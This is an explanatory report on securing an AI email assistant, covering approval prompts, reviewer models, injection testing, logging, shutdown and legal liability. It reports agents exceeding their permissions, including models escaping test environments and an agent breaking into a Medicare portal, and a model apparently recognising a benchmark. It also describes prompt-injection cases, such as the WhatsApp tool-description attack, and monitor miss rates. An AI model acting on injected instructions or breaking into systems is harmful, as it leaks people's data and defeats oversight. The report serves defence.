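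The firm gives up the chance to catch some errors when it cuts approvals from 120 to six. Nobody would see the assistant search for "password reset" in the middle of a mail summary, which might be the first sign of an injection. An email to Ms Okafor would go out without anyone checking the renewal date. Dropping approval for the 20 drafts adds little risk, because the employee reads them before using them anyway.

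How much protection this loses depends on how many bad actions people catch when the harness does ask them.

### How often people approve without looking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most prompts concern harmless commands that a careful reader would also approve, so that figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they do object when they have something worth reading. But a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have turned the checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

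*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of assistants mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had let the assistant approve its own actions, and 31 involved prompts that didn't explain what the command would do. Because the sample includes only cases where something went wrong, it doesn't show how often automatic approval fails.

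Anthropic also paid for a controlled study of 1,053 professional testers. Partway through a coding session, one ordinary prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Suppose those rates applied at the firm, with 17% for the first 50 prompts of the day and 5% for the rest. An employee who approved all 120 calls would catch about 10% of the bad ones. With only six prompts, the employee would catch 17% of the bad actions among those six and none of the others. The firm therefore gives up a 10% chance of stopping a bad search or reply in exchange for somewhat closer review of the actions that could do the most harm.

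The testers weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose than someone handling a client's file. Anthropic also had a product decision to justify. But university researchers have found similar inattention. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with assistants that the researchers had secretly compromised, including a mail assistant that leaked information in a reply and then deleted the evidence. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% of participants spotted anything odd. This rose to 20% with a reminder beside every answer and 25% with an alert that interrupted their work. Technical experts did slightly worse than other participants.

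In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people working with a coding assistant. The participants readily identified faulty work when a check visibly failed, but they often missed defects that produced no warning, and remained confident in their judgement. A wrong renewal date in a well-written email produces no warning, but the harness can visibly flag an unfamiliar address.

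### What an approval request should show

An employee who sees only "The assistant wants to send an email. Allow?" has no details to check. Even the recipient and file name may not be enough, as an example in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) shows. A user tells an assistant to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden text in a supplier's note makes the assistant copy the raw invoice rows into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so the problem is visible only in the earlier steps.

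They tested four versions of the approval request on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions about email, documents and purchasing.

| What the request showed | Unsafe actions approved | Harmless actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Exact details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
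| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped. It is less certain that stating the effect works better than providing a log, because each version had only 20 participants and the difference could be chance. Half the requests were malicious, which probably made participants more alert than they would be in an office. Even so, with the best version they approved about a quarter of the unsafe actions.

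The times suggest that the firm's 20 seconds per approval allows for a fairly uninformative request. At 33.2 seconds each, six approvals take about three minutes and 120 take about 66 minutes, so a firm that asks for few approvals has time to make each request informative.

For the email about the lease, a good request would show:

- **the original request**, in the employee's own words
- **the recipient**, and whether the address came from the client register or from an email
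- **the full text and any attachments**, including which client's files they came from
- **the effect**, such as "sends the renewal date in Ms Okafor's lease to Ms Okafor"

If someone impersonated Ms Okafor, the origin of the address might be the only clue. The harness should take this information from its own record of tool calls, as Hossain and colleagues do, because a hijacked model could write a reassuring description of a theft. If the recipient or text changes after approval, the employee should have to approve it again.

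### Undo, delay and batch review

Making an action reversible can protect the firm better than asking a person to approve it, since people often notice a mistake only after it happens. A developer can let the assistant move messages to the trash but not empty it. The assistant can also share a file through a link that expires after a week and that the employee can cancel, although cancelling the link doesn't retrieve copies already downloaded.

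Email can't be recalled reliably, but the firm can delay sending it. A queue outside the assistant's control could hold each reply to a known client for ten minutes, with a button to cancel it. Correct replies would then go out without the employee having to do anything. The delay only helps if the employee checks the queue, so replies written overnight should wait until morning.

Batch review collects several actions for one decision. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the dominant approach in current assistants is to run the whole task and have the user confirm only the final result. That suits a folder of drafts but not emails that have already been sent. The firm could hold the ten replies and show them in two batches, at 11:00 and 16:00, which would interrupt the employee twice instead of ten times. An "approve all" button would undo most of the benefit, so the employee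 should have to open each reply.

The employee could also approve a plan before the assistant starts. Claude Code users' 39% rejection rate suggests that people engage with plans, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with. The developer still needs code that keeps the assistant to the approved plan.

### A second model as reviewer

A model can also review actions in place of a person. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a reviewer that receives the user's messages and the assistant's tool calls, but not the assistant's explanations or the text that tools return. This means the assistant can't persuade the reviewer to approve an action, and a malicious email doesn't reach the reviewer directly. A fast first check flags anything suspicious, and a slower second check reconsiders the flagged actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the assistant looks for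 a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person takes over.

Results for this reviewer vary enormously with the test. The first three rows come from the engineering post, the next two from Anthropic's August announcement, and the last from a report on an outside stress test, Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

| Test | Error rate |
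|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% missed |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers | 11% missed (the testers missed 86.4%) |
| Attacks written by Apollo Research, a safety company, after improvements | 7% missed |
| 128 deliberately ambiguous situations | 81% missed |

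The 17% is a rough estimate because it rests on 52 cases, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 81% comes from situations in which the user's permission was unclear, and many of the risky changes were file edits that never went to the reviewer, which helps explain why the figure is so far from the other results. Anthropic's own tests showed a similar weakness in judging permission. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to.

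At the firm, an employee might write "sort out the Mill Street file", and the assistant might try to share that file with the landlord's agent. A reviewer can identify the sharing as risky, but only the employee knows whether "sort out" included it. The reviewer also never receives search results, so it can't determine whether an address came from the client register or from a stranger's email, but ordinary code can check this.

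A person is much less useful for rechecking clear-cut dangers that the reviewer has already checked. In the study of 1,053 testers, people caught only six dangerous commands that the reviewer had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

A false alarm rate of 0.4% would be tolerable. With 4,800 tool calls a day across the firm, it would block about 19 harmless calls a day. In most cases the assistant would only have to try again, without taking up an employee's time.

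OpenAI has a similar reviewer for Codex, its coding assistant. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies actions in place of the user. It reviews only requests to cross a boundary, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, which also warns that it is "not a deterministic security guarantee". If the firm used a reviewer like this but treated sending email as an ordinary permitted action, the reviewer would not check the emails.

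An independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned found that none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with the automated reviewer on. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with OpenAI's reviewer, succeeded 5.83% of the time. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without a reviewer, so the models' own resistance explains most of Anthropic's result.

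Wang and colleagues argue that people are still needed because a model can't recover an intention that the user never expressed. As of April 2026, they found no production system that relied on a model alone to judge whether an action was safe. Companies have since moved towards automated review. Anthropic made it the default for many Claude Code users in August, and announced in October that it would become the default in most Claude apps on individual and team plans. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

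At a firm on one of those plans, a model could be approving actions that staff think they are approving themselves. The staff should check the setting after each major update and, where the product allows it, keep their own list in code of actions that require a person's approval. An automated reviewer can then check the searches, drafts and routine replies, which no employee would read 114 times a day. An employee should still approve new recipients, shared files and deletions, because those decisions often depend on something only the employee knows.

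## Testing before launch and responding when something goes wrong

Filters miss attacks, and employees approve bad emails. Before connecting its assistant to real mail, the hypothetical firm should measure how often its own assistant fails and know how to stop it when it does.

### A test plan for one assistant

The technical staff need somewhere safe to test. They could create a mailbox of 500 invented messages and a folder of invented client files, connect the assistant to both with its usual permissions, and redirect everything it sends to an account they control. The invented data should be as untidy as the real data, for example with two clients called Martin and a lease filed under "Mill Street".

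| Test | What the staff do | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tasks | Make 50 requests, ten for each regular task, five times each | 250 |
| Planted injections | Hide 20 different instructions in five places, and try each ten times | 1,000 |
| Direct tool calls | Bypass the model and ask the harness to do forbidden things | 30 |
| Shutdown | Switch the assistant off in the middle of a job | 5 |

The five hiding places are the body of an email, its subject line, an attachment, a client file and the text that a connector returns. At 30 seconds each, the 1,000 injection tests take a little over eight hours, so they can run overnight.

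The staff repeat each request because the same prompt can lead to different actions. A few of the ordinary requests should require the assistant to stop and ask, such as "send Martin the final accounts".

To score a run, the staff should check the test accounts rather than rely on the assistant's description of what it did. They should record separately whether the model attempted the harmful action and whether the action went through. If the model tried to forward mail in 40 of the 1,000 runs and the sending proxy blocked all 40, the model is vulnerable to injection even though the proxy works. They should also count the ordinary tasks the assistant finished while under attack, because an assistant that refused every request would pass every injection test.

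The direct tool calls follow David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use any tool the assistant can call. A staff member writes a call that a hijacked model might produce, such as an email to an address outside the client register, and sends it straight to the harness, so the test doesn't need a clever injection. The code should refuse every time, so even one failure is a bug to fix, and there is no need to estimate a failure rate. These 30 runs take a few minutes and are probably the most useful in the plan.

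### AgentDojo and the trouble with fixed attacks

AgentDojo, the benchmark behind several of the results in earlier sections, works in much the same way. Its original 2024 version has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security tests, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal. For example, the user might ask for a summary of some messages, one of which contains planted instructions to forward a login code. Ordinary code then inspects the simulated account to check what the assistant did.

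The benchmark measures the share of tasks the assistant finishes without an attack, the share it finishes during one, and the share of attacks that achieve their goal. A developer can use it to compare models and defences. But its tools are simulated, so it doesn't test the firm's own connectors, scopes or approval rules.

Testing with a fixed set of attacks can greatly understate the risk. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute (later renamed CAISI) ran AgentDojo on an assistant that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers then wrote new attacks for this model, and the strongest of those succeeded 81% of the time against the same assistant.

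Those figures are for a model that is long out of date, but the problem with fixed attacks remains, as PIGuard's results against an adapted attack showed in 2026. The firm should give somebody a day to attack the assistant by hand, changing each attempt in response to the last, and add any attack that succeeds to the permanent tests.

Recent models resist far better. The next table includes two success rates from the independent evaluation that Anthropic commissioned.

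### Why a low success rate can mislead

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, the chance over 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% (Anthropic's latest models) | 0.9% | 8.6% | 59% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
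| 5.83% (GPT-5.6 Sol with reviewer) | 45% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

An attacker who can send email automatically could easily make a thousand attempts. At the firm, that would be 25 messages to each of the 40 employees.

Attempts are rarely independent, however, as the January 2025 test shows. When the testers repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had independently had a 57% chance of success, almost every attack would have succeeded at least once. Some attacks must therefore have failed all 25 times.

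An average success rate of 1% across 100 attacks can mean that each attack works 1% of the time, or that 99 never work and one works every time. In the second case, an attacker who finds the working attack needs to send only one email. The staff should therefore report the result for each attack as well as the average, and treat any attack that works repeatedly as a reason to delay the launch.

Even if no attack succeeds in *n* independent test runs, the true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*, which is 0.3% for the firm's 1,000 runs. If the assistant reads 600 malicious emails in a year, and each has a 0.3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 84%. This calculation also assumes that real attackers use attacks like the ones in the test, but they would probably look for better ones.

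The tests are still useful. If attacks succeed 20% of the time in testing, that is a good reason not to launch, and the tests also show which of two designs is weaker. But a low success rate doesn't justify giving the assistant broader access.

### Testing again after every change

A new model, a reworded prompt or an updated connector can make earlier test results unreliable. The firm controls most of these changes, but the provider of a rented model can update it and has no clear duty to warn the firm. If the provider offers dated versions, the firm should choose one and test the next version on the invented mailbox before switching to it.

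Running the full plan after every small change would soon become tedious. After any change, the staff could run a short set of tests, made up of the 30 direct tool calls and perhaps 50 others. They could run the full set when the model or a tool changes. They should also run the short set each week, in case something changed without their knowledge.

Small differences between two test results mean little. Chance could easily explain a rise from two successful injections in 1,000 attempts to six, but a rise to 20 needs investigation before the new version goes live.

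The firm should keep its tests private and write some new ones each time. Models can recognise a published benchmark, as Claude Fable 5 apparently did, and a provider may have trained its model on the published attacks.

### Checking tools before the assistant uses them

Mario Vuksan writes in his opinion piece *Your AI agent is only as safe as the packages it downloads* (2026) that nearly all of 2026's agent incidents came through the software supply chain. Vuksan runs a company that checks software for hidden threats, so he has a commercial interest in the claim. But an assistant is unusually exposed to bad components, because a tool can harm it without running any malicious code on the deploying firm's computers.

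In *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025), researchers at the security company Invariant Labs used the Model Context Protocol to give an assistant a working WhatsApp connector and a harmless-looking tool that they controlled. After the user approved the second tool, the researchers changed its description, which the harness puts in the prompt. The new description contained instructions for misusing the WhatsApp connector, and the assistant sent the user's message history to the researchers.

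The attack didn't require malicious code in the WhatsApp connector or a call to the malicious tool. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help because the assistant had legitimate access to the messages. Asking the user for approval offered some protection, but the researchers could push the stolen text out of view in the approval window.

Three measures would make this attack harder at the firm. The first is an allow list of tools the harness may load, which blocks everything else, including a lookalike of an approved connector. The second is to fix each tool's version so that the harness can't install a new release until somebody has checked it. The third is to read each tool's description as carefully as code, looking for mentions of other tools, addresses, or instructions to hide something from the user. The staff can then save a fingerprint of the approved text, a short code calculated from it,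 and have the harness block the tool if the fingerprint changes.

| What goes wrong | Allow list | Fixed version | Description fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries to add a lookalike connector | Blocks it | No effect | No effect |
| An approved connector has a malicious new release | No effect | Blocks it until staff upgrade | Blocks it only if the description changed |
| A connector on its maker's servers changes its description | No effect | Usually no effect | Blocks it |
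| The same connector starts copying the firm's mail | No effect | Usually no effect | No effect |

Nothing in the last row stops the theft, because a connector running on its maker's servers can change its behaviour without changing anything the firm can inspect. A connector on the firm's own computers is easier to contain. NIST, NSA and CISA advise limiting an agent's network access to a strict allow list where possible and sending any traffic it needs through a monitored gateway. A local mail connector could then reach the mail service but not a stranger's server.

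The firm should also load only the tools the current task needs. If every tool is always loaded, a calendar connector's description is in the prompt even while the assistant reads Ms Okafor's file.

### What to log and where to keep it

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends that organisations log at least the prompts, model outputs, tool calls and queries to the retrieval system, which finds documents for the model to read. If the assistant acts for people, the organisation also needs to know who asked, which rules applied and who approved what. A useful record of one request might contain the following.

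| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Number 318, the employee's name and exact words |
| Versions | Model, prompt, harness and each connector |
| Text the model received | The lease and four emails, with the source of each |
| Tool calls | A search for "Okafor", then an email to her address |
| Decisions | Which rule allowed each call, and who approved it |
| Result | The mail service's identifier for the sent message |

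The harness should write this record. If the assistant writes its own log, a hijacked model could leave out the theft.

The log belongs in a separate account, where the harness can add entries but not read, change or delete them. An attacker who takes over the assistant can then add false entries but can't remove true ones. Staff should keep the administrator password for that account away from the computer that runs the assistant.

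SANS, a security training organisation, asks whether a company could prove that nobody had tampered with its files or only say that it had found no evidence of tampering. One way to prove it is to include in each log entry a fingerprint of the previous entry. Changing an old entry then breaks the chain of fingerprints. Someone who controlled the whole log could recalculate the fingerprints, so staff should save the latest one somewhere else each day. The mail service's own log provides a second check, because the assistant can't write to it.

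If each of the firm's 1,200 daily requests produces 100 kilobytes of log, a working year produces about 30 gigabytes. That is cheap to store, but nobody will read it, so the staff can set alerts for a few events that should be rare, such as a refused call, a burst of deletions, or a search for "password reset". They could also plant a false client file that no real task needs and get an alert whenever the assistant opens it. A broad search might open the file innocently, so that alert is a reason to check the log, not proof of an attack.

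### Stopping an assistant that is already running

Summer Yue's messages telling OpenClaw to stop didn't work, and the firm shouldn't rely on chat messages to stop its agent either. *First Hours* (2026), an informal playbook from AI Investigations, gives a better approach, which is to revoke the agent's credentials at the services it uses. The mail service will then reject the agent's tool calls even if the model keeps producing them.

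Because an access token can outlive its revocation, a hijacked assistant that makes 20 calls a minute could make up to 1,200 more before a one-hour token expires. The firm therefore needs a faster switch as well:

1. Block all calls at the sending and filtering proxies, which takes effect immediately.
2. Hold the queue of outgoing mail, so that replies already waiting don't leave.
3. Revoke the assistant's refresh tokens and disable its registration with the mail and file services.
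4. Stop the scheduler, every running job and any sub-agents, so that nothing restarts the assistant.
5. Copy the logs, memory and current prompts before anybody deletes or restarts anything.
6. Look for effects that outlast the assistant, such as forwarding rules, shared links or false notes in its memory.

If the firm hasn't built proxies, it has to start with the third step and accept the delay. Changing the model or rewriting the prompt can wait until the assistant has lost its access.

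Saul (2026), who manages a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends doing some of this work before any incident. A company should list every key, service account and delegated token its system uses, and draw up a decision tree showing which parts it can isolate without stopping the business and the consequences of doing nothing. At the firm, turning off only the send tool would be a tolerable first response to one strange email, because employees would still have a read-only assistant. If the assistant has opened the false client file and nobody knows why, the staff should turn everything off.

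Any employee should have permission to turn the assistant off, since the technical staff may be asleep when something goes wrong, but only named people should have permission to turn it back on. If the alarm is false, the firm loses only an hour of convenience. Fast containment is becoming more urgent as attackers also use AI agents. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that the US cyber security agency issued defensive guidance in December.

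The firm can practise responding to an incident without touching the assistant. In-Q-Tel (2026), a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies, runs 60-minute role-play exercises in which something goes wrong with a fictional AI system. A version for the firm might begin with a client phoning at 18:00 to ask why she has received someone else's accounts. The exercise could usefully reveal that nobody in the room knows how to revoke the assistant's tokens.

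### The ten practices of October 2026

NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their ten voluntary practices mainly for organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, but add that the practices "may also apply to deployers". The NSA (2026) goes further in its own announcement, strongly encouraging all organisations that use such systems to adopt the practices.

Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed in one summer that their models had got out of test environments and broken into real systems. These incidents explain why the agencies worry about agents copying a model's weights or coordinating in secret. A firm that rents a model to answer mail doesn't face those problems, but most of the headings still suit it, as the table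 shows. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, groups the headings by the same five stages. The table's last column is an interpretation for a firm of 40.

| Stage | Practice | What the firm could do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Limit access and build the off switch |
| Prepare | 2. Build organisational and personnel readiness | Put one person in charge and hold a drill |
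| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | Send alerts about refused calls |
| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | Trigger a test alert each month and see who responds |
| Respond | 5. Collect, retain and analyse evidence | Save logs and memory before restarting |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | Block calls and revoke tokens |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Add the incident to the tests and rerun them |
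| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | Phone the clients whose files leaked |
| Report | 9. Notify government | Find out beforehand whom to contact |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | Publish what happened, without client details |

Under the first practice, the agencies recommend a written policy that sets a response for each defined scenario, and software that carries out those responses automatically. The firm's rule that stops the assistant after five deletions is a small example. The agencies also tell organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. An assistant searching for a way to finish its task may find an unused administrator account that no employee has noticed in years.

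The agencies warn against relying only on other AI systems for monitoring, according to Johnson. But the president of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that the big laboratories monitor their test environments almost entirely with AI because people can't read that much data. The firm has far less to read, so a person can look at every alert. Under the guidance, senior leaders should also take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, once they have been told the risks. At the firm, a partner should therefore approve the restart, since the technical staff may feel pressure from colleagues who want their assistant back.

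The agencies count only uninstructed actions as SI control incidents, so a leak caused by a stranger's email would fall outside the definition. It would still meet NIST's older definition of a cybersecurity incident. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while information or a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident. The firm often won't know during the first hour which kind it has, but it can follow the same steps in either case.

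The practices also cover near-misses, meaning events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the assistant picks the wrong Martin and an employee catches the mistake, the firm should still record it, because a busy employee might miss it next time.

NIST's planned work includes updating its general guide to incident response and clarifying what model developers, deployers and users should each do, according to its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which summarises a May meeting of more than 400 people. Until that work is finished, the Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026) has a part on the responsibilities of providers and their customers. Hengesbaugh (2026), in *Thought for the week*, recommends it to companies revising their incident response plans and observes that few have yet updated them for AI incidents.

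### Late notice of the Medicare breach

A breach in Australia shows how reporting can go wrong. In June 2026, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI later told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information.

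Emails that a minister tabled in parliament let Tom Williams reconstruct the delay in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
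| 11 September | The agency's security team notices the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | Word has reached the prime minister's office | 92 |

The first 54 days were mostly a failure of detection. OpenAI found the breach during a retrospective review of billions of agent runs, so any alerts it had either didn't fire or didn't lead anyone to the portal. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because OpenAI's security team already had a record of the breach. The team may have needed some of that time to check what the agent had accessed, but it could have sent a short warning first and the details later.

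OpenAI then sent its notice at 2:42 am to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, with the heading "security vulnerability". Services Australia staff opened it almost 36 hours later in a daily sweep. The agency was responsible for part of that delay, and for some of the further time the news took to reach the prime minister's office. But an email to a public inbox is a poor way to tell a government that an AI agent has been inside one of its systems.

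Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and he complained to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. By then the government was looking into whether the agent had compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). The late disclosure had delayed that investigation, because for nearly three months nobody in Canberra knew there was anything to look for.

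### Do the practices neglect victims?

Parnes (2026) writes in a December opinion article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, that the October practices leave victims "dangerously exposed". The criticism is partly right. The practices, from NIST, NSA and CISA, are voluntary and address the organisation that runs the agent, so they give a victim nothing to enforce. Someone who learns that another company's agent has been in their systems will find little in the ten headings about what to do next.

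The agencies do give victims some consideration. Their eighth practice is to coordinate with affected parties, and their second includes setting up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The channel would help a company that notices a strange agent in its network and wants to find the owner. It would not have helped Services Australia, which started investigating only after OpenAI's email arrived. When a victim hasn't noticed anything, the duty to contact it matters much more than the channel.

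The firm could be the victim of a break-in by an AI agent or the source of one. SANS suggests a plan for break-ins by another company's agent that covers whom to call, what information to request and what the firm owes its own customers. The firm should publish a security contact and have somebody check its messages every day. It should also keep the emergency numbers of its model provider and connector makers outside the mail system, in case it has to turn off its mail.

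If the firm's assistant leaks a file, someone should record when the firm first learned of it, because legal deadlines may run from that moment. Someone Ms Okafor knows should phone her as soon as the firm has good reason to think her file leaked, even if staff are still reading logs. She needs to know which documents leaked, who may have them, and whether any bank details or passwords in them need changing. Waiting until the firm understands exactly how the injection worked would give the thief days to use her file.

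## Legal liability when an assistant causes harm

A prompt phone call limits the harm from Ms Okafor's leaked file, but someone still has to bear the remaining loss. The voluntary schemes for dividing responsibility give her no claim against anyone, so she depends on the general law of contract, negligence and data protection, along with a few newer statutes on AI and software. Her legal position would be quite different in Croatia than in California.

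### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

In a negligence claim, the injured person usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused a loss. Published guidance can help show whether the care was reasonable, so Ms Okafor's lawyer could offer the Five Eyes guidance as evidence of what a careful firm would have done.

The firm's lawyer might quote the same document. A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), a law-firm summary from May, repeated the advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and the advice to begin with lower-risk tasks and expand as controls mature. Ms Okafor would rely on the first and the firm on the second. Summaries like this also make it harder for the firm to argue that it couldn't have known about the danger.

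The firm can't defend itself just by showing that other small firms skip the same precaution. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tug owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios, even though few tugs carried them. The judge, Learned Hand, later wrote that leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*.

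Suppose a list of approved recipients would cost the firm $3,000 a year to maintain, and without it there is a 4% chance each year of a leak that costs clients $200,000. The expected loss is 0.04 × $200,000, or $8,000, so the firm should have had the list. If the chance were 1%, the expected loss would be only $2,000, less than the cost of the list, and the firm could reasonably have gone without it. Nobody can estimate this probability well for prompt injection, and courts rarely do the arithmetic, but the comparison shows why omitting a cheap precaution is harder to excuse than omitting an expensive one such as CaMeL.

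Some legislatures have given voluntary standards a defined legal effect. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence to certain negligence claims over data breaches if its security programme reasonably conforms to a recognised framework, such as NIST's SP 800-53. NIST has no finished controls for agents, so a firm might qualify for the defence without having taken any steps to secure its assistant.

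Contracts and regulators' orders can also make guidance binding. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive practices, and its settlements often require a company to run a written security programme, with outside assessments, for 20 years. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*.

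A subpoena demands evidence but doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The inquiries could end with no action, a settlement or a lawsuit, and they won't decide whether Ms Okafor gets any money. The FTC's power also extends beyond AI laboratories. If the firm's website promised that client files were secure while one credential opened all 40 mailboxes, the FTC could treat that promise as deceptive.

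The EU has a similar mechanism under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026. A company under investigation by the European Commission's AI Office can offer commitments, and the Office can make them binding. A company that breaks one can face a fine, as well as daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. The Office mainly supervises companies that make both the model and the system built on it, so the firm would more likely deal with a national authority.

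### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has no separate category for agents. The AI Act Service Desk, a help service run by the Commission, explains that the existing rules for AI systems and general-purpose models also cover agents. A company's obligations depend on its role and on how risky the use is.

In the EU, a company that trains a general-purpose model must document the model's capabilities and limitations for the businesses that build on it, and keep that documentation current. This partly fills one of the gaps in the earlier account of the leak, where nobody had a duty to warn the firm about a weaker update. Providers of the most capable models must also manage wider risks, including those from autonomous use.

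The Act's definition of "provider", reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 25*, includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name, even free of charge. The provider may therefore be a different company from the one that trained the model. The invented firm built its assistant for its own use, so it is probably both provider and deployer. Shoosmiths' *EU AI Act defining key roles in the value chain* confirms that a company can be both. If the firm had subscribed to a finished assistant, it would be only a deployer.

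That matters little for ordinary correspondence, because most of the heavy duties apply only to "high-risk" systems. But suppose a partner asks the assistant to rank 200 job applicants. Recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses, and according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The firm would then have to manage risks, keep logs and arrange human oversight as if it had designed a recruitment product.

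The original supplier would have to help by disclosing known limitations and failure modes and giving access for testing. These duties do not apply if the supplier has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one, which gives suppliers a reason to put that restriction in their standard terms.

The same article sets a duty for tool providers that the voluntary schemes mostly leave out. A company supplying a model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access that the provider needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt. Since the July amendments, breaking this duty can lead to a fine.

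| Date | What applies from then | Effect on the firm |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, and a duty concerning staff's AI literacy | Support staff in learning to use the assistant |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose models | Ask for the model's documentation |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency duties, and the AI Office's full enforcement powers | Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
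| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment | None unless the firm adopts such a use |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Probably none |

Older guides often give August 2026 as the start date for the duties on high-risk uses, but the July amendments postponed them. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) emphasises that the amendments did not suspend the bans or the duties of model providers. Whether the transparency rule applies to the firm's email depends on who sends it. If the assistant answers Ms Okafor by itself, she should be told that an AI system wrote to her. The duty probably doesn't arise if an employee checks and sends the draft, because she is then dealing with the employee.

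The AI Act gives Ms Okafor no right to compensation, but a breach of it could help her show in court that the firm or the provider had been careless.

### Data protection and other people's mail

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does give her such a right. It applies as soon as the assistant reads a message from or about an identifiable person. The firm is the "controller" because it decides why and how the assistant reads mail. The model provider is usually a "processor", which handles the data on the firm's instructions. The maker of a hosted connector may also be a processor.

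People who write to the firm haven't agreed to let a model read their messages, so the firm needs a legal basis other than consent. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", which requires the firm to weigh its interest in faster replies against the interests of the people concerned. The firm needs an additional, stricter justification to process a medical certificate attached to an email. It must also explain the practice in its privacy notice and have a contract with each processor. If the risk to people is likely to be high, the firm must complete a written impact assessment before it starts.

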